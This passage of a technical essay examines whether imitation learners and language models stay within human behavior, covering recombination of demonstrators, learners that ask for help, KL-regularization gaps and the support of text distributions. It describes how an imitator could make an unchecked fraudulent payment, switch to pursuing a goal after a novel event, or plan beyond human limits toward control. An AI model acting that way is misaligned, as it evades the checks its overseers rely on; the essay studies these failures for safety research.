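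Selection can combine people even when the imitator is perfect. A user might ask about a code in one session and a contract in the next, then use both answers in one project. Each session contains only what one person could have written, so the mixture bound holds for each session. The finished project could draw on both specialists, and the bound doesn't cover projects that span sessions.

Abreu and colleagues call another mechanism "skill generalization." Suppose one group of writers knows which company employs Ana, and another group knows where that company has its headquarters. Nobody in either group knows which city Ana's employer is based in. A network could learn both facts and a general rule for chaining facts together, because one rule is simpler than memorizing every answer separately. Cunningham gives a similar example in which two people have each measured the height of the land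 near their own homes. A learner that fits a smooth curve through both sets of measurements may estimate the height of the land in between better than either person.

This is harder to prevent than switching at a shared state, because a longer memory doesn't help. The question about Ana's employer never came up in training, so the mixture doesn't determine the answer and the network has to generalize. Most knowledge combined this way is harmless and useful, though, and an imitator that knows more than any one person doesn't necessarily act differently from people.

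### Predicting everyone is harder than being anyone

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a program trained on human text couldn't become more capable than humans. He argued that predicting a text, which is what GPTs (OpenAI's language models) are trained to do, can require far more ability than writing it.

One of his examples is again the product of two large primes followed by its factors. Another is a scientific paper, where researchers get the results by running an experiment but the network has to predict them from the preceding text. A writer can also spend hours on a passage that the network must predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

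None of this shows that the network would combine people. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes. She can play that person, mistakes included, without being as error-prone herself. While she stays in character, the audience sees only the person she is playing, and Cohen and Hutter could accept that.

His point about identifying authors is more relevant to recombination. He describes "figuring out exactly who's talking" as a hard inference problem. Solving it means calculating $\Pr(i\mid h)$, which keeps a perfect imitator from switching between people. Andreas's small network had to distinguish only three types of author, while a large model has to distinguish millions of authors, many of whom wrote very little.

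Uncertainty about the author causes problems only when the network fails to treat its own words as further evidence about who is writing, or gives that evidence too little weight.

In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter objected that the difficulty of predicting text is little evidence of what a network with limited resources will learn. The commenter argued that such a network would hardly use those resources to predict somebody's made-up words. The commenter also suggested that humanity could predict its own writing much better if each person studied one other person in depth, but a single network has to divide its resources among everyone. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to deny that imitating human text limits a program to human ability, and the commenter accepted this.

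The commenter's picture is more worrying for recombination. A network with limited resources would probably share most of its machinery among authors and distinguish between them only where doing so improves its predictions. If a difference between two clerks affects one action in a thousand, learning it barely improves the average prediction, even if that action is approving an invoice.

### Imitating planners

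A program that switches between people at random will seldom produce a particular plan. With two demonstrators and ten shared states, any one route has a probability of 1 in 2,048. A program that searched the routes could choose the desired one every time. Ghugare and colleagues describe dynamic programming, a method used in reinforcement learning, as considering every way of joining the recorded trajectories and selecting the best. They see no guarantee that imitators can do this on request, even when the input includes a goal. Training pairs each state only with goals that the same demonstrator later reached, so in the five-state example an imitator would never have been trained to go from state 2 to state 4.

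*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) gives a reason to think that an imitator might learn to search anyway. Because people plan, Krueger argues, a flexible learner that favors simple explanations should come to approximate human planning. It is unlikely to learn exactly the right process, so it may become a planner whose aims differ from those of the people it imitates. For example, a person may think only a certain distance ahead, or care about a result only up to a point, and the learner might acquire the planning without the limit.

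Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He said the errors might be harmless, and developers might be able to rule out planners by restricting what the learner can represent. He also noted that people act on information the learner doesn't have, so it may reproduce their decisions through a very different process. Ghugare and colleagues' missing labels are an example of this, because the learner has to infer from the screen which job a clerk holds, while the clerk already knows.

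The argument also applies to a single demonstrator, so it doesn't depend on combining different people's behavior. It is relevant here because a planner could use fragments of many people's behavior. If it knew how to do everything each clerk can do, it could search for a sequence of actions that serves its purpose, including one that no clerk would ever complete.

Cohen and Hutter answer a version of Krueger's argument in which the learner replaces human planning with optimal planning. They argue that such a learner would explain the training set as a whole badly, and that nobody could collect a dataset of purely optimal actions because people can't reliably recognize them. They think optimal planning would typically mean taking control of the world to ensure success. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper isn't doing anything like that.

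They also consider whether a learner might settle on a wrong explanation that is only a small change away from the right one. They expect training to make the change, since it scores each explanation by its own fit to the data. This seems right when the two explanations fit the records differently. But if a person's planning limit never affected her recorded behavior, a planner without the limit would fit just as well, so training for fit would not favor adding the limit.

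The reply gives more reason to doubt that an imitator would cause extinction than that it would make an unchecked payment, because it relies on the large gap between how people plan and how an optimal planner would. An imitator could register a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it with only an ordinary person's ability to plan, if it had the three clerks' know-how and lacked their reluctance to do one another's jobs.

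## The view that a guarantee needs a learner that asks for help

When an imitator reaches a session that no clerk could have produced, the records don't determine its next step, but an ordinary network will act anyway. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues designed a learner that returns such decisions to the demonstrator. They proved that if the demonstrator is unlikely enough to do something, this learner is unlikely to do it too. On this middle view, a safety bound over behaviors is possible, but only for a learner that can decline to act.

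### When the learner acts and when it asks

The learner starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy that may depend on the whole history, and each has a prior weight $w(\pi)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\pi\mid h)\propto w(\pi)\prod_{k\,:\,\text{demonstrator chose }a_k}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}).$$

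The product leaves out the learner's own actions, which are no evidence about the demonstrator.

The learner then ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The developer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The model in $n$th place has at most $1/n$ of that combined weight, so the top set never contains more than $1/\alpha$ models.

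For each action, the learner takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and acts with that probability. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The learner uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action:

$$\theta(h)=1-\sum_a\ \min_{\pi\in\text{top set}}\pi(a\mid h).$$

Suppose the learner has four models of how the approval clerk treats a matching invoice, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

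| Model | Weight | Share of the running total | In the top set? | Approve | Send back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | yes | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | 0 | 1 |

The learner approves with probability 0.80, sends the invoice back with probability 0.05, and asks for help with probability 0.15. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 adds model C, which raises the probability of asking to 0.45. Lowering it to 0.01 also adds model D, which raises the probability of asking to 0.95.

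Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each client wants four features, such as a Michelin star, to appear with particular frequencies, and quits once the recommendations clearly don't match them. The learner had about half a million models of the agent and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client wanted a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the learner asked for help on about 4% of the steps that required one. This is encouraging, but the learner's models included the true agent, and they all had the same simple form.

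### What the theorem bounds

In the table, suppose model A is correct. When the learner asks, the clerk sends the invoice back 5% of the time, so the total chance of sending it back is $0.05+0.15\times0.05=0.0575$. That is 1.15 times the clerk's own rate, and 1.15 is 1 plus the chance of asking. In general, as long as the true model is in the top set,

$$\pi_{\text{im}}(a\mid h)\le(1+\theta(h))\,\pi_{\text{dem}}(a\mid h),$$

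where $\pi_{\text{im}}$ includes the actions the demonstrator chooses when asked. If the demonstrator would never take an action, its probability stays at zero.

The true model could drop out of the top set if the demonstrator behaved unusually for a while. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of this ever happening is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain why in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They treat the reciprocal of the true model's weight as a stock price, which on average never rises. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. So the true model's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

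The main theorem covers whole histories. Let $B$ be any set of histories of $t$ steps, and let $D$ be the part of $B$ in which the true model stays in the top set. With $|\mathcal A|$ available actions,

$$P_{\text{im}}(D)\le\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2s}{27\,P_{\text{dem}}(B)}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_{\text{dem}}(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3},\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

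The less likely the demonstrator would be to bring about $B$, the lower the upper bound on the learner's chance of doing so while the true model stays in the top set. As the demonstrator's probability goes to zero, so does the bound.

$B$ can be any set of histories, so the theorem, like the mixture bound, covers behaviors such as an unchecked payment as well as exact texts. Nobody has to list them in advance or program the learner to recognize them.

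### A case with numbers

The size of the ceiling is another matter. Take two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 on the true model, an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps. Then

$$s=2\times10^{12}\times2{,}412\approx4.8\times10^{15},\qquad t^2s\approx4.8\times10^{21}.$$

A ceiling of 1 tells us nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. A step in the proof makes it easy to find where the ceiling drops below that:

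$$P_{\text{dem}}(B)<e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}\approx e^{-16.9\text{ million}}.$$

As a decimal, this number has more than seven million zeros after the point. Lowering the ceiling to 1% would require a demonstrator probability of about $e^{-78\text{ million}}$. There is also a chance, at most $0.0001/0.01=1\%$, that the true model drops out of the top set at some point.

Hardly any possible behavior is that unlikely. Suppose every action the clerk would ever take has at least a one-in-a-million chance. Leaving aside randomness in the software, even her least likely sequence of 1,000 actions has a probability of at least $e^{-13{,}816}$, which is enormous by comparison. In her case, the theorem is useful only for behavior with a probability of exactly zero, meaning things she would never do. The learner can't produce that behavior while the true model is in the top set, so the total risk is at most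 1% over the learner's whole lifetime, including the period when it is still learning.

The general formula is also much looser than it has to be. The chance of asking is never more than 1, so each step can at most double the probability of a history. Over 1,000 steps this gives

$$P_{\text{im}}(D)\le2^{1000}P_{\text{dem}}(B)\approx10^{301}P_{\text{dem}}(B).$$

This is still useless for a behavior the clerk shows once in a million sessions. But if the chances of asking added up to no more than 5 along every history in $B$, the factor would be at most $e^5$, or about 148, and the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior would stay below about 1 in 6,700. However, $B$ might consist of exactly the unusual histories in which the learner asks far more than it normally does. The theorem has to allow for this, which is a large part of why it is so weak.

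The limit on asking is just as loose. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most $s$, even over infinite time, so asking must eventually become rare. But with these numbers, the learner could ask at every step for more than four quadrillion steps without breaking the limit. In the travel simulation, the same formula gives a limit of about $2\times10^{50}$ for a run of 32,768 steps. The simulation suggests that the method can work much better than has been proved, at least when the list of models is this tidy.

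### The true demonstrator has to be on the list

The theorem assumes that one of the learner's models is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues call this a main weakness, since any computer model of a person will be wrong somewhere. They think a good enough approximation might also keep bad events unlikely, but they don't prove this. The developer also has to set $\alpha$ well below the true model's prior weight without knowing that weight.

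A weight of 0.01 is also very high for a model of a human being. In the replies to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post announcing the research, Paul Christiano estimated that the true model's weight is probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$. He described a hard case in which a million models start with equal weight, and each wrong model disagrees with the true one about a single, different decision. The models then disagree at every decision, but each answer rules out only one of them, so the learner has to ask about a million times. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w$.

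Cohen replied that his bound was even worse than that, but that the hard case was far-fetched. He argued that most wrong models would fail early, and that if each observation eliminated half of the competing models, the true model's weight would roughly double each time. The published paper suggests letting the demonstrator act alone for a while and treating the resulting weight as the new prior. If the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and $\alpha$ stays at a hundredth of the weight, the threshold in the 1,000-step case moves from $e^{-16.9\text{ million}}$ to about $e^{-99{,}000}$. But even if every observation doubled the true model's weight, overcoming Christiano's figure would take $10^{14}$ observations.

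Vanessa Kosoy suggested that a learner could ask for help less often by guarding only against malign models. She assumed that these have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and that the true model has at least $\delta$. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner could act whenever one of two actions leads the other by more than $\varepsilon$, and it would need to ask roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$ questions. Christiano agreed that this resolved the problem for such demonstrators, but he thought $\varepsilon/\delta$ could well be $2^{100}$ or more.

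For recombination, $\varepsilon$ would have to include innocent models too. A model in which the clerk does whatever the screen calls for is a natural guess about office work, and it would lead to unchecked payments. But the records are strong evidence against it. The registration clerk always logs out when an invoice needs approval, and this memoryless model, fitted to the whole office, gives that only a 50% chance. After 20 such sessions, its weight has fallen by a factor of about a million relative to a model that takes into account who registered the supplier.

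### Who answers, and how the world responds

The theorem on bad events also requires fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on who chose the earlier actions. A fraudster who sends false invoices only when he knows a program is on duty breaks this condition. The clerk also breaks it if she gets careless because she assumes the program has checked everything.

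The theorem is about a single demonstrator, but a demonstrator's policy can depend on the whole history, so an office of several clerks can count as one. That demonstrator is a mixture that picks a clerk for each session, and it is no more likely to do harm than its worst member. But answers to the imitator's requests for help must come from the same mixture. Suppose the imitator has registered a supplier, isn't sure what to do about the invoice, and asks for help. The registration clerk would tell it to log out. If the company sends all invoice questions to the approval clerk, she will approve the invoice, and the company's way of answering questions will have combined two people's behavior. A human has at least looked at the invoice, which may be good enough for the office, but the theorem no longer covers what happens next.

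### Why averaging the models gives less

An ordinary Bayesian imitator has the same models and weights, but it averages the models' predictions and always acts. With the four models in the table, it would send back 14.5% of matching invoices, almost three times the clerk's true rate. This error shrinks as records of matching invoices accumulate. Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain why a similar error persists in situations the records don't cover.

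They measure the difference between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite if $p$ ever does something that $q$ never does. Training an imitator $\beta$ on a trusted demonstrator $\tau$ makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ small, which ensures that $\beta$ gives some probability to everything $\tau$ does. Developers may then train a reward-seeking program $\pi$ and keep $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ small, hoping that $\pi$ will also stay close to $\tau$. But the paper's Proposition 1 shows that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, both of these divergences can be at most $\varepsilon$ while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is infinite.

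An example with one action is enough to prove this. Suppose the registration clerk never approves invoices, while $\beta$ and $\pi$ both approve one with probability 0.01. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ is about 0.01 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ is zero, but $\pi$ sometimes approves an invoice, which the clerk would never do.

This proposition shows only that such a gap is possible. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that new situations make it hard to avoid, at least for the idealized learner that gives some weight to every rule a computer could follow. The proof generalizes the case of the payment clerk who behaves normally until the first day she can approve her own invoices. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. For any model $\nu$ of the demonstrator, there is another model $\nu'$ that copies $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then pursues some goal as effectively as possible.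 If describing the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the prior weights satisfy

$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)}\ge2^{-\Delta}.$$

As with the two rules for the payment clerk, data from before $E$ can't change this ratio, and every model has a counterpart like this. When $E$ happens, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to the switched behavior, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way. A reward-seeking program that stays close to the imitator can switch to that behavior while diverging from the imitator by an amount that depends on $\Delta$ and not on how long the task lasts.

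More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Their experiment with Mixtral fits the idea of a one-time switch. The simulated teacher used up much of its allowed divergence on its first few silences, and further silence added little to the divergence. When they made the conversations longer without raising the limit, silence was at least as common as before.

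### Recombined sessions are often new situations

A recombined session is often a new event with a short description, such as "this session contains both a registration and an approval". Models that make the same predictions on every recorded session can make completely different predictions about what follows such an event, and the records provide no basis for choosing between them.

A small error can therefore put the imitator in a situation where it has almost no evidence about what to do. Suppose an imitator that averages its models wrongly approves an invoice after one registration in 10,000. The records contain evidence against that approval, so more records would make it rarer. But they don't cover what happens after it. If half the remaining weight is on models that pay any approved invoice, the imitator makes an unchecked payment after one registration in 20,000.

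The learner that asks for help wouldn't make the first error while the true model was in its top set, because the registration clerk would never give that approval. If a supervisor handed it such a session halfway through, it would ask what to do as long as its top models disagreed.

Still, a recombined session doesn't always look new to the learner. If every model on the list uses only the current screen, every screen is familiar, and the models' predictions come to agree. The learner then almost never asks for help, and it makes an unchecked payment in one session in twelve, as the memoryless imitator did. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the clerks' real policy is on the list, and that policy depends on the history. The developer gets no warning of this, because the learner asks only about differences that its models can represent.

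### Using the cautious imitator to restrain other programs

Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose restraining a reward-seeking program with the cautious imitator instead of the averaging one. As long as the true model is in the top set, the minimum over that set is never higher than the demonstrator's own probability. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the cautious imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator. They summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Averaging leaves some probability on any action the imitator can't rule out, whereas the minimum is zero if any model in the top set gives the action zero probability.

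If the top models disagree enough, every action gets a probability of zero and the program has to stop or ask for help. The method is also intractable, so nobody has tested it on a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks might stand in for the top models, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

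Bengio and colleagues tested a related safety check in a small game. A program chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The check blocked an option if it was too dangerous according to any model in the top set. When $\alpha$ was near zero, the check blocked almost every option, so explosions were rare but the program earned little. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it blocked few options and explosions were common. At values in between, this cautious check did about as well as one that averaged all the models.

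### Cheaper ways of asking or declining

Other researchers avoid listing every possible demonstrator. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes a learner that, given enough time, avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Its learner asks when a situation is too unlike the ones it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, so the measure of similarity is crucial. If two sessions count as similar because the screens match, the learner may miss the difference that matters, which is who registered the supplier, and not ask for help.

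In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose replacing imitation with a predictor that treats human writing as evidence of what people claimed, and a separate check that withholds an answer when the predicted harm is too high. For their safety argument, they measure harm by what an ideal reasoner would predict from the available data. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, so a harmful combination that the data gives no reason to expect could still pass the check.

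*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method that current models can run. It draws an output from one of several models and tends to reject it if the other models would rarely have produced it. After $R$ rejections it gives no answer. For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of producing one is at most $R$ times the average chance for the safest $s$ models. The developer chooses $s$ but doesn't need to know which models are the safest. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time, but the method never leaked it. It declined to answer 37% of the time at $R=1$ and never at $R=4$.

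This wouldn't necessarily stop recombination. Three networks trained on the same office records could all learn to approve and pay after registering, and would then agree on the unchecked payment. Training each network on a different clerk's records would avoid that, but the networks would overlap so little that the method would rarely produce an answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that even safe language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as the output gets longer.

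## Why the support of a distribution over long texts rules nothing out

Long texts can be worded in so many ways that even two safe language models may almost never produce the same one. Applied to exact trajectories, the imitation claim says that the model stays within the support of human text, but this doesn't separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. If "human text" means everything people could write, the support contains almost every string, including harmful ones. If it means only the training text, even harmless long outputs almost always fall outside the support.

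### Everything people could write

People mistype, paste the wrong thing and quote each other. Programmers publish pages of random digits. A fraud investigator may copy a forged invoice into a report word for word, so even honest writers have some chance of producing the forged text. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, suggest that "ate" might have zero probability after "I went to the", but anyone discussing their example could write those words. They also say it isn't entirely clear what the true distribution of natural language means, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

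The model's own support is easier to work out. A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(i\mid h)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A softmax computes each token's probability from the exponential of a finite number, and such an exponential is never zero. As *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes, every token therefore has positive probability, and so does every finite text that the generation rules permit. Training can make a text extremely unlikely, but it can't remove the text from the support.

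If there is even one string that no person could write, the exact-text claim is false for every such model, however well trained. If there is no such string, the claim is true, but it is also true of an untrained network that produces random tokens.

Zero probabilities are more useful when there are only a few possible actions, like pressing one of the buttons in the payments office. When the action is writing a page of text, hardly any page has a probability of exactly zero.

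### Everything in the training data

The vocabulary of OLMo 2, an open language model, has 100,278 tokens, according to Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each of 1,000 positions, which is roughly 800 words of English, the number of possible strings is

$$(10^5)^{1000}=10^{5000}.$$

A corpus of $10^{13}$ tokens holds at most about $10^{13}$ passages of that length, because each passage starts at a different token. It therefore contains at most about one in $10^{4987}$ of the possible passages.

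Most of those strings are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only the ones that read like English. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character. At that rate there are about $2^{4000}$, or $10^{1204}$, typical texts of 4,000 characters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is consistent with Shannon's figure. Scheibner and colleagues found that the uncertainty per character was within the range Shannon estimated after 100 characters of context, and kept falling slowly out to about 10,000. But even at half a bit per character, there would be about $10^{602}$ typical texts, and the corpus would hold almost none of them.

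*Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) represents this kind of support as a prefix tree, which records the tokens that follow each prefix in the data. At 2.56 nats per token, there are about $10^{13}$ typical sequences of 12 tokens, so most longer sequences appear in the corpus at most once. After a prefix that appears only once, the tree has a single branch, and a model confined to the tree could only reproduce the rest of the document containing that prefix.

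*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proposes a formal model in which reciting counts as failure. An algorithm sees strings from an unknown language one at a time. It succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only strings that belong to the language and that it hasn't yet seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can do this for any countable list of infinite candidate languages, although for some lists no algorithm can reliably work out which language it is seeing.

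A corpus can't show what people would never write, just as the payment clerk's records couldn't show what she would do once she could approve invoices herself. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) points out that impossibility results in this model come from incomplete information, so they apply to every network architecture.

It isn't even easy to tell whether a text is in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still finished about 40% of the passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 passages and a small OLMo 2 model, which finished more than 60%. Liu and colleagues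 found that some passages still had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces in the data, while others were predictable, such as counting. When they deleted partial matches as well, the share fell to about 1%. They concluded that no single length of overlap is a good test of whether a text is in the training data.

### What a probability threshold would exclude

One fix is to count a text as human only if people would write it with at least some minimum probability $\varepsilon$. This kind of cutoff works much better for the total probability of a correct answer than for the probability of a single long text. *The Invisible Leash* uses a similar cutoff to study whether models can solve problems, and applies it to the probability of giving any correct answer, added up over all the ways of wording one.

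At one bit per character, a typical 4,000-character text has a probability near $2^{-4000}$. A much higher probability cutoff would exclude nearly everything people write at that length. A cutoff at $2^{-4000}$ could admit as many as $2^{4000}$ texts, since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. It would remove most gibberish but do very little to prevent harm.

Suppose that one human text in a million at this length carries out a fraud. If $x$ is one of those texts, then

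$$-\log_2P(x)=-\log_2P(\text{fraud})-\log_2P(x\mid\text{fraud})\approx20+4000.$$

The fraudulent purpose accounts for about 20 bits and the choice of words for about 4,000. Even if just one text in a trillion were fraudulent, the purpose would account for only 40 bits.

Small changes of wording can together lower a text's probability far more than the fraudulent purpose does. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences of 10 to 16 words from novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage". The original was typically more probable by about 0.4 nats per token, mostly because the author's word fitted better. For a 15-token sentence, that makes the edited version about 400 times less likely. One such edit in each of 50 sentences would lower the text's log-probability by about 430 bits, more than 20 times as much as the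 fraudulent purpose does, and the text would still mean nearly the same thing.

Genre also affects how probable a text is. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems take significantly more bits per character than web text. If the difference were only 0.1 bits per character, a 4,000-character poem would take 400 bits more than a web page of the same length. A probability cutoff low enough to admit the poem would also admit a fraudulent letter in plain business prose.

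Dividing by length doesn't solve this. The 20 bits average 0.005 bits per character over 4,000 characters. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.74 bits per character for long prose by GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose. The difference between these two bodies of ordinary writing is six times as large as 0.005 bits per character.

Probability thresholds can detect memorized wording well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set them by measuring the probability a model assigns to comparable text it never trained on. For 50-token passages from books, the thresholds for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. At 2.56 nats per token, a typical passage of that length has a probability of about $10^{-56}$, so one that clears the threshold is much more predictable than ordinary prose. But the thresholds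 don't distinguish a memorized safety warning from a memorized threat.

### Sampling methods that set probabilities to zero

Developers often remove unlikely tokens before the model chooses one. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes this as an attempt to recover a conservative estimate of the true distribution. If $A(h)$ is the set of allowed tokens after history $h$, and $Z(h)$ is their total probability, the new probabilities are

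$$\pi_{\text{trunc}}(i\mid h)=\begin{cases}\pi(i\mid h)/Z(h)&\text{if } i\in A(h),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The methods differ in how they choose the allowed set. The first three definitions below follow *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026). In the example, the text so far is "The invoice is", and the model gives "approved" a probability of 50%, "overdue" 30%, "attached" 15% and "purple" 5%.

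| Method | Tokens it keeps | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with k = 2 | The k likeliest | approved, overdue |
| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | The smallest set whose total probability exceeds p | approved, overdue, attached |
| Min-p, set to 0.2 | Those at least 0.2 times as likely as the likeliest | approved, overdue, attached |
| Greedy | The likeliest one | approved |

When sampling is truncated, the support does rule texts out. With top-k sampling at $k=50$, a model given a particular prompt can produce at most $50^{1000}\approx10^{1699}$ of the $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. With greedy sampling, it can produce only one.

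Dropping low-probability tokens can even make the exact-text claim true. Finlayson and colleagues assume that the model never underestimates a token's true log-probability by more than $\delta$, so it gives each token at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. If a token could never come next, the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1, so the model gives those tokens a total of at least $e^{-\delta}$ and the impossible token at most $1-e^{-\delta}$. Dropping every token at or below this cutoff leaves only tokens that could come next. With a $\delta$ of 0.1, the cutoff is about 9.5%, which would remove "purple" in the example.

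If this holds at every step, the whole text has a positive true probability, so somebody could have written it. That is probably the strongest guarantee string support can offer, and it still allows a lot of harm. A model can write "Please release the payment today" using only likely words, even if nobody checked the invoice. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that cutoffs also discard some tokens that people really use. An honest letter may therefore be impossible to produce because the supplier has a rare surname.

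### How often model text is new

Researchers measure novelty by checking whether each n-gram (a sequence of $n$ words or tokens) in a model's output appears in the training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that sequences longer than six words were almost always new.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, ran this test on Pythia-12B and its 334 billion tokens of training data. They generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each. In these documents, 93% of the 10-token sequences and 99% of the 100-token sequences were absent from the training data. In documents that people wrote after the training data was collected, the figures were 98% and 100%. So the model copied somewhat more than people do, and much of what it copied was software licenses and standard code. With greedy sampling,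 the share of new 10-token sequences fell to 69%.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave newer models openings written by people and searched about 600 billion tokens of pre-2023 text for matches. They measured the share of words that fell within matching stretches of at least 10 words.

| Kind of text | Original human continuation | Pretrained model | Same model after post-training |
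|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 64.7% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Fiction | 67.6% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| News | 55.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| College essays | 51.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| Opinion pieces | 18.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |

The human figures are high partly because the index includes some of the sources those texts came from, so they aren't evidence that people copy more than models. The index also only approximates each model's training data. Still, most of the models' words fell outside long matches in every category, and post-training made the models' output overlap less with the indexed text.

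None of these figures measures how often a model does something that no person does. People write new 10-token sequences in nearly every sentence, so a new sequence is not a sign of new behavior. The figures also depend heavily on sampling settings. In a small test in *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a method that steered away from probable words produced roughly twice as many 4-token sequences absent from OLMo 2's training data as min-p sampling did.

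Exact matching also misses copies. Nik Khah found that a 140-word paragraph from a book in the training data typically had no exact match there, because a different quotation mark or line break prevents one. Conversely, when he deliberately misquoted twelve famous lines, two of his misquotations turned out to be versions that people had actually written.

Merrill and colleagues say they measured verbatim novelty because novelty of meaning is harder to define. They suggest that the verbatim figure may be an upper limit on novelty of meaning, since repeating somebody's words usually repeats what they meant. That seems reasonable for a text on its own, but not for what the text is used to do. In the payments office, the registration clerk writes "I have checked this supplier" after every check. An imitator that writes the same sentence without checking anything has copied her wording exactly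 but told a lie she never told. A rule against that lie has to group texts by what they are used to do, not by their wording.

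## Defining behaviors by what they do

To state a bound over behaviors, start with a function $f$ that takes a trajectory and returns a description of what it does. In the payments office, $f$ might turn a session log into "registers a supplier and logs out". Many logs get the same description, so each description marks out one behavior, with probability

$$P^f(d)=\sum_{\tau:\,f(\tau)=d}P(\tau).$$

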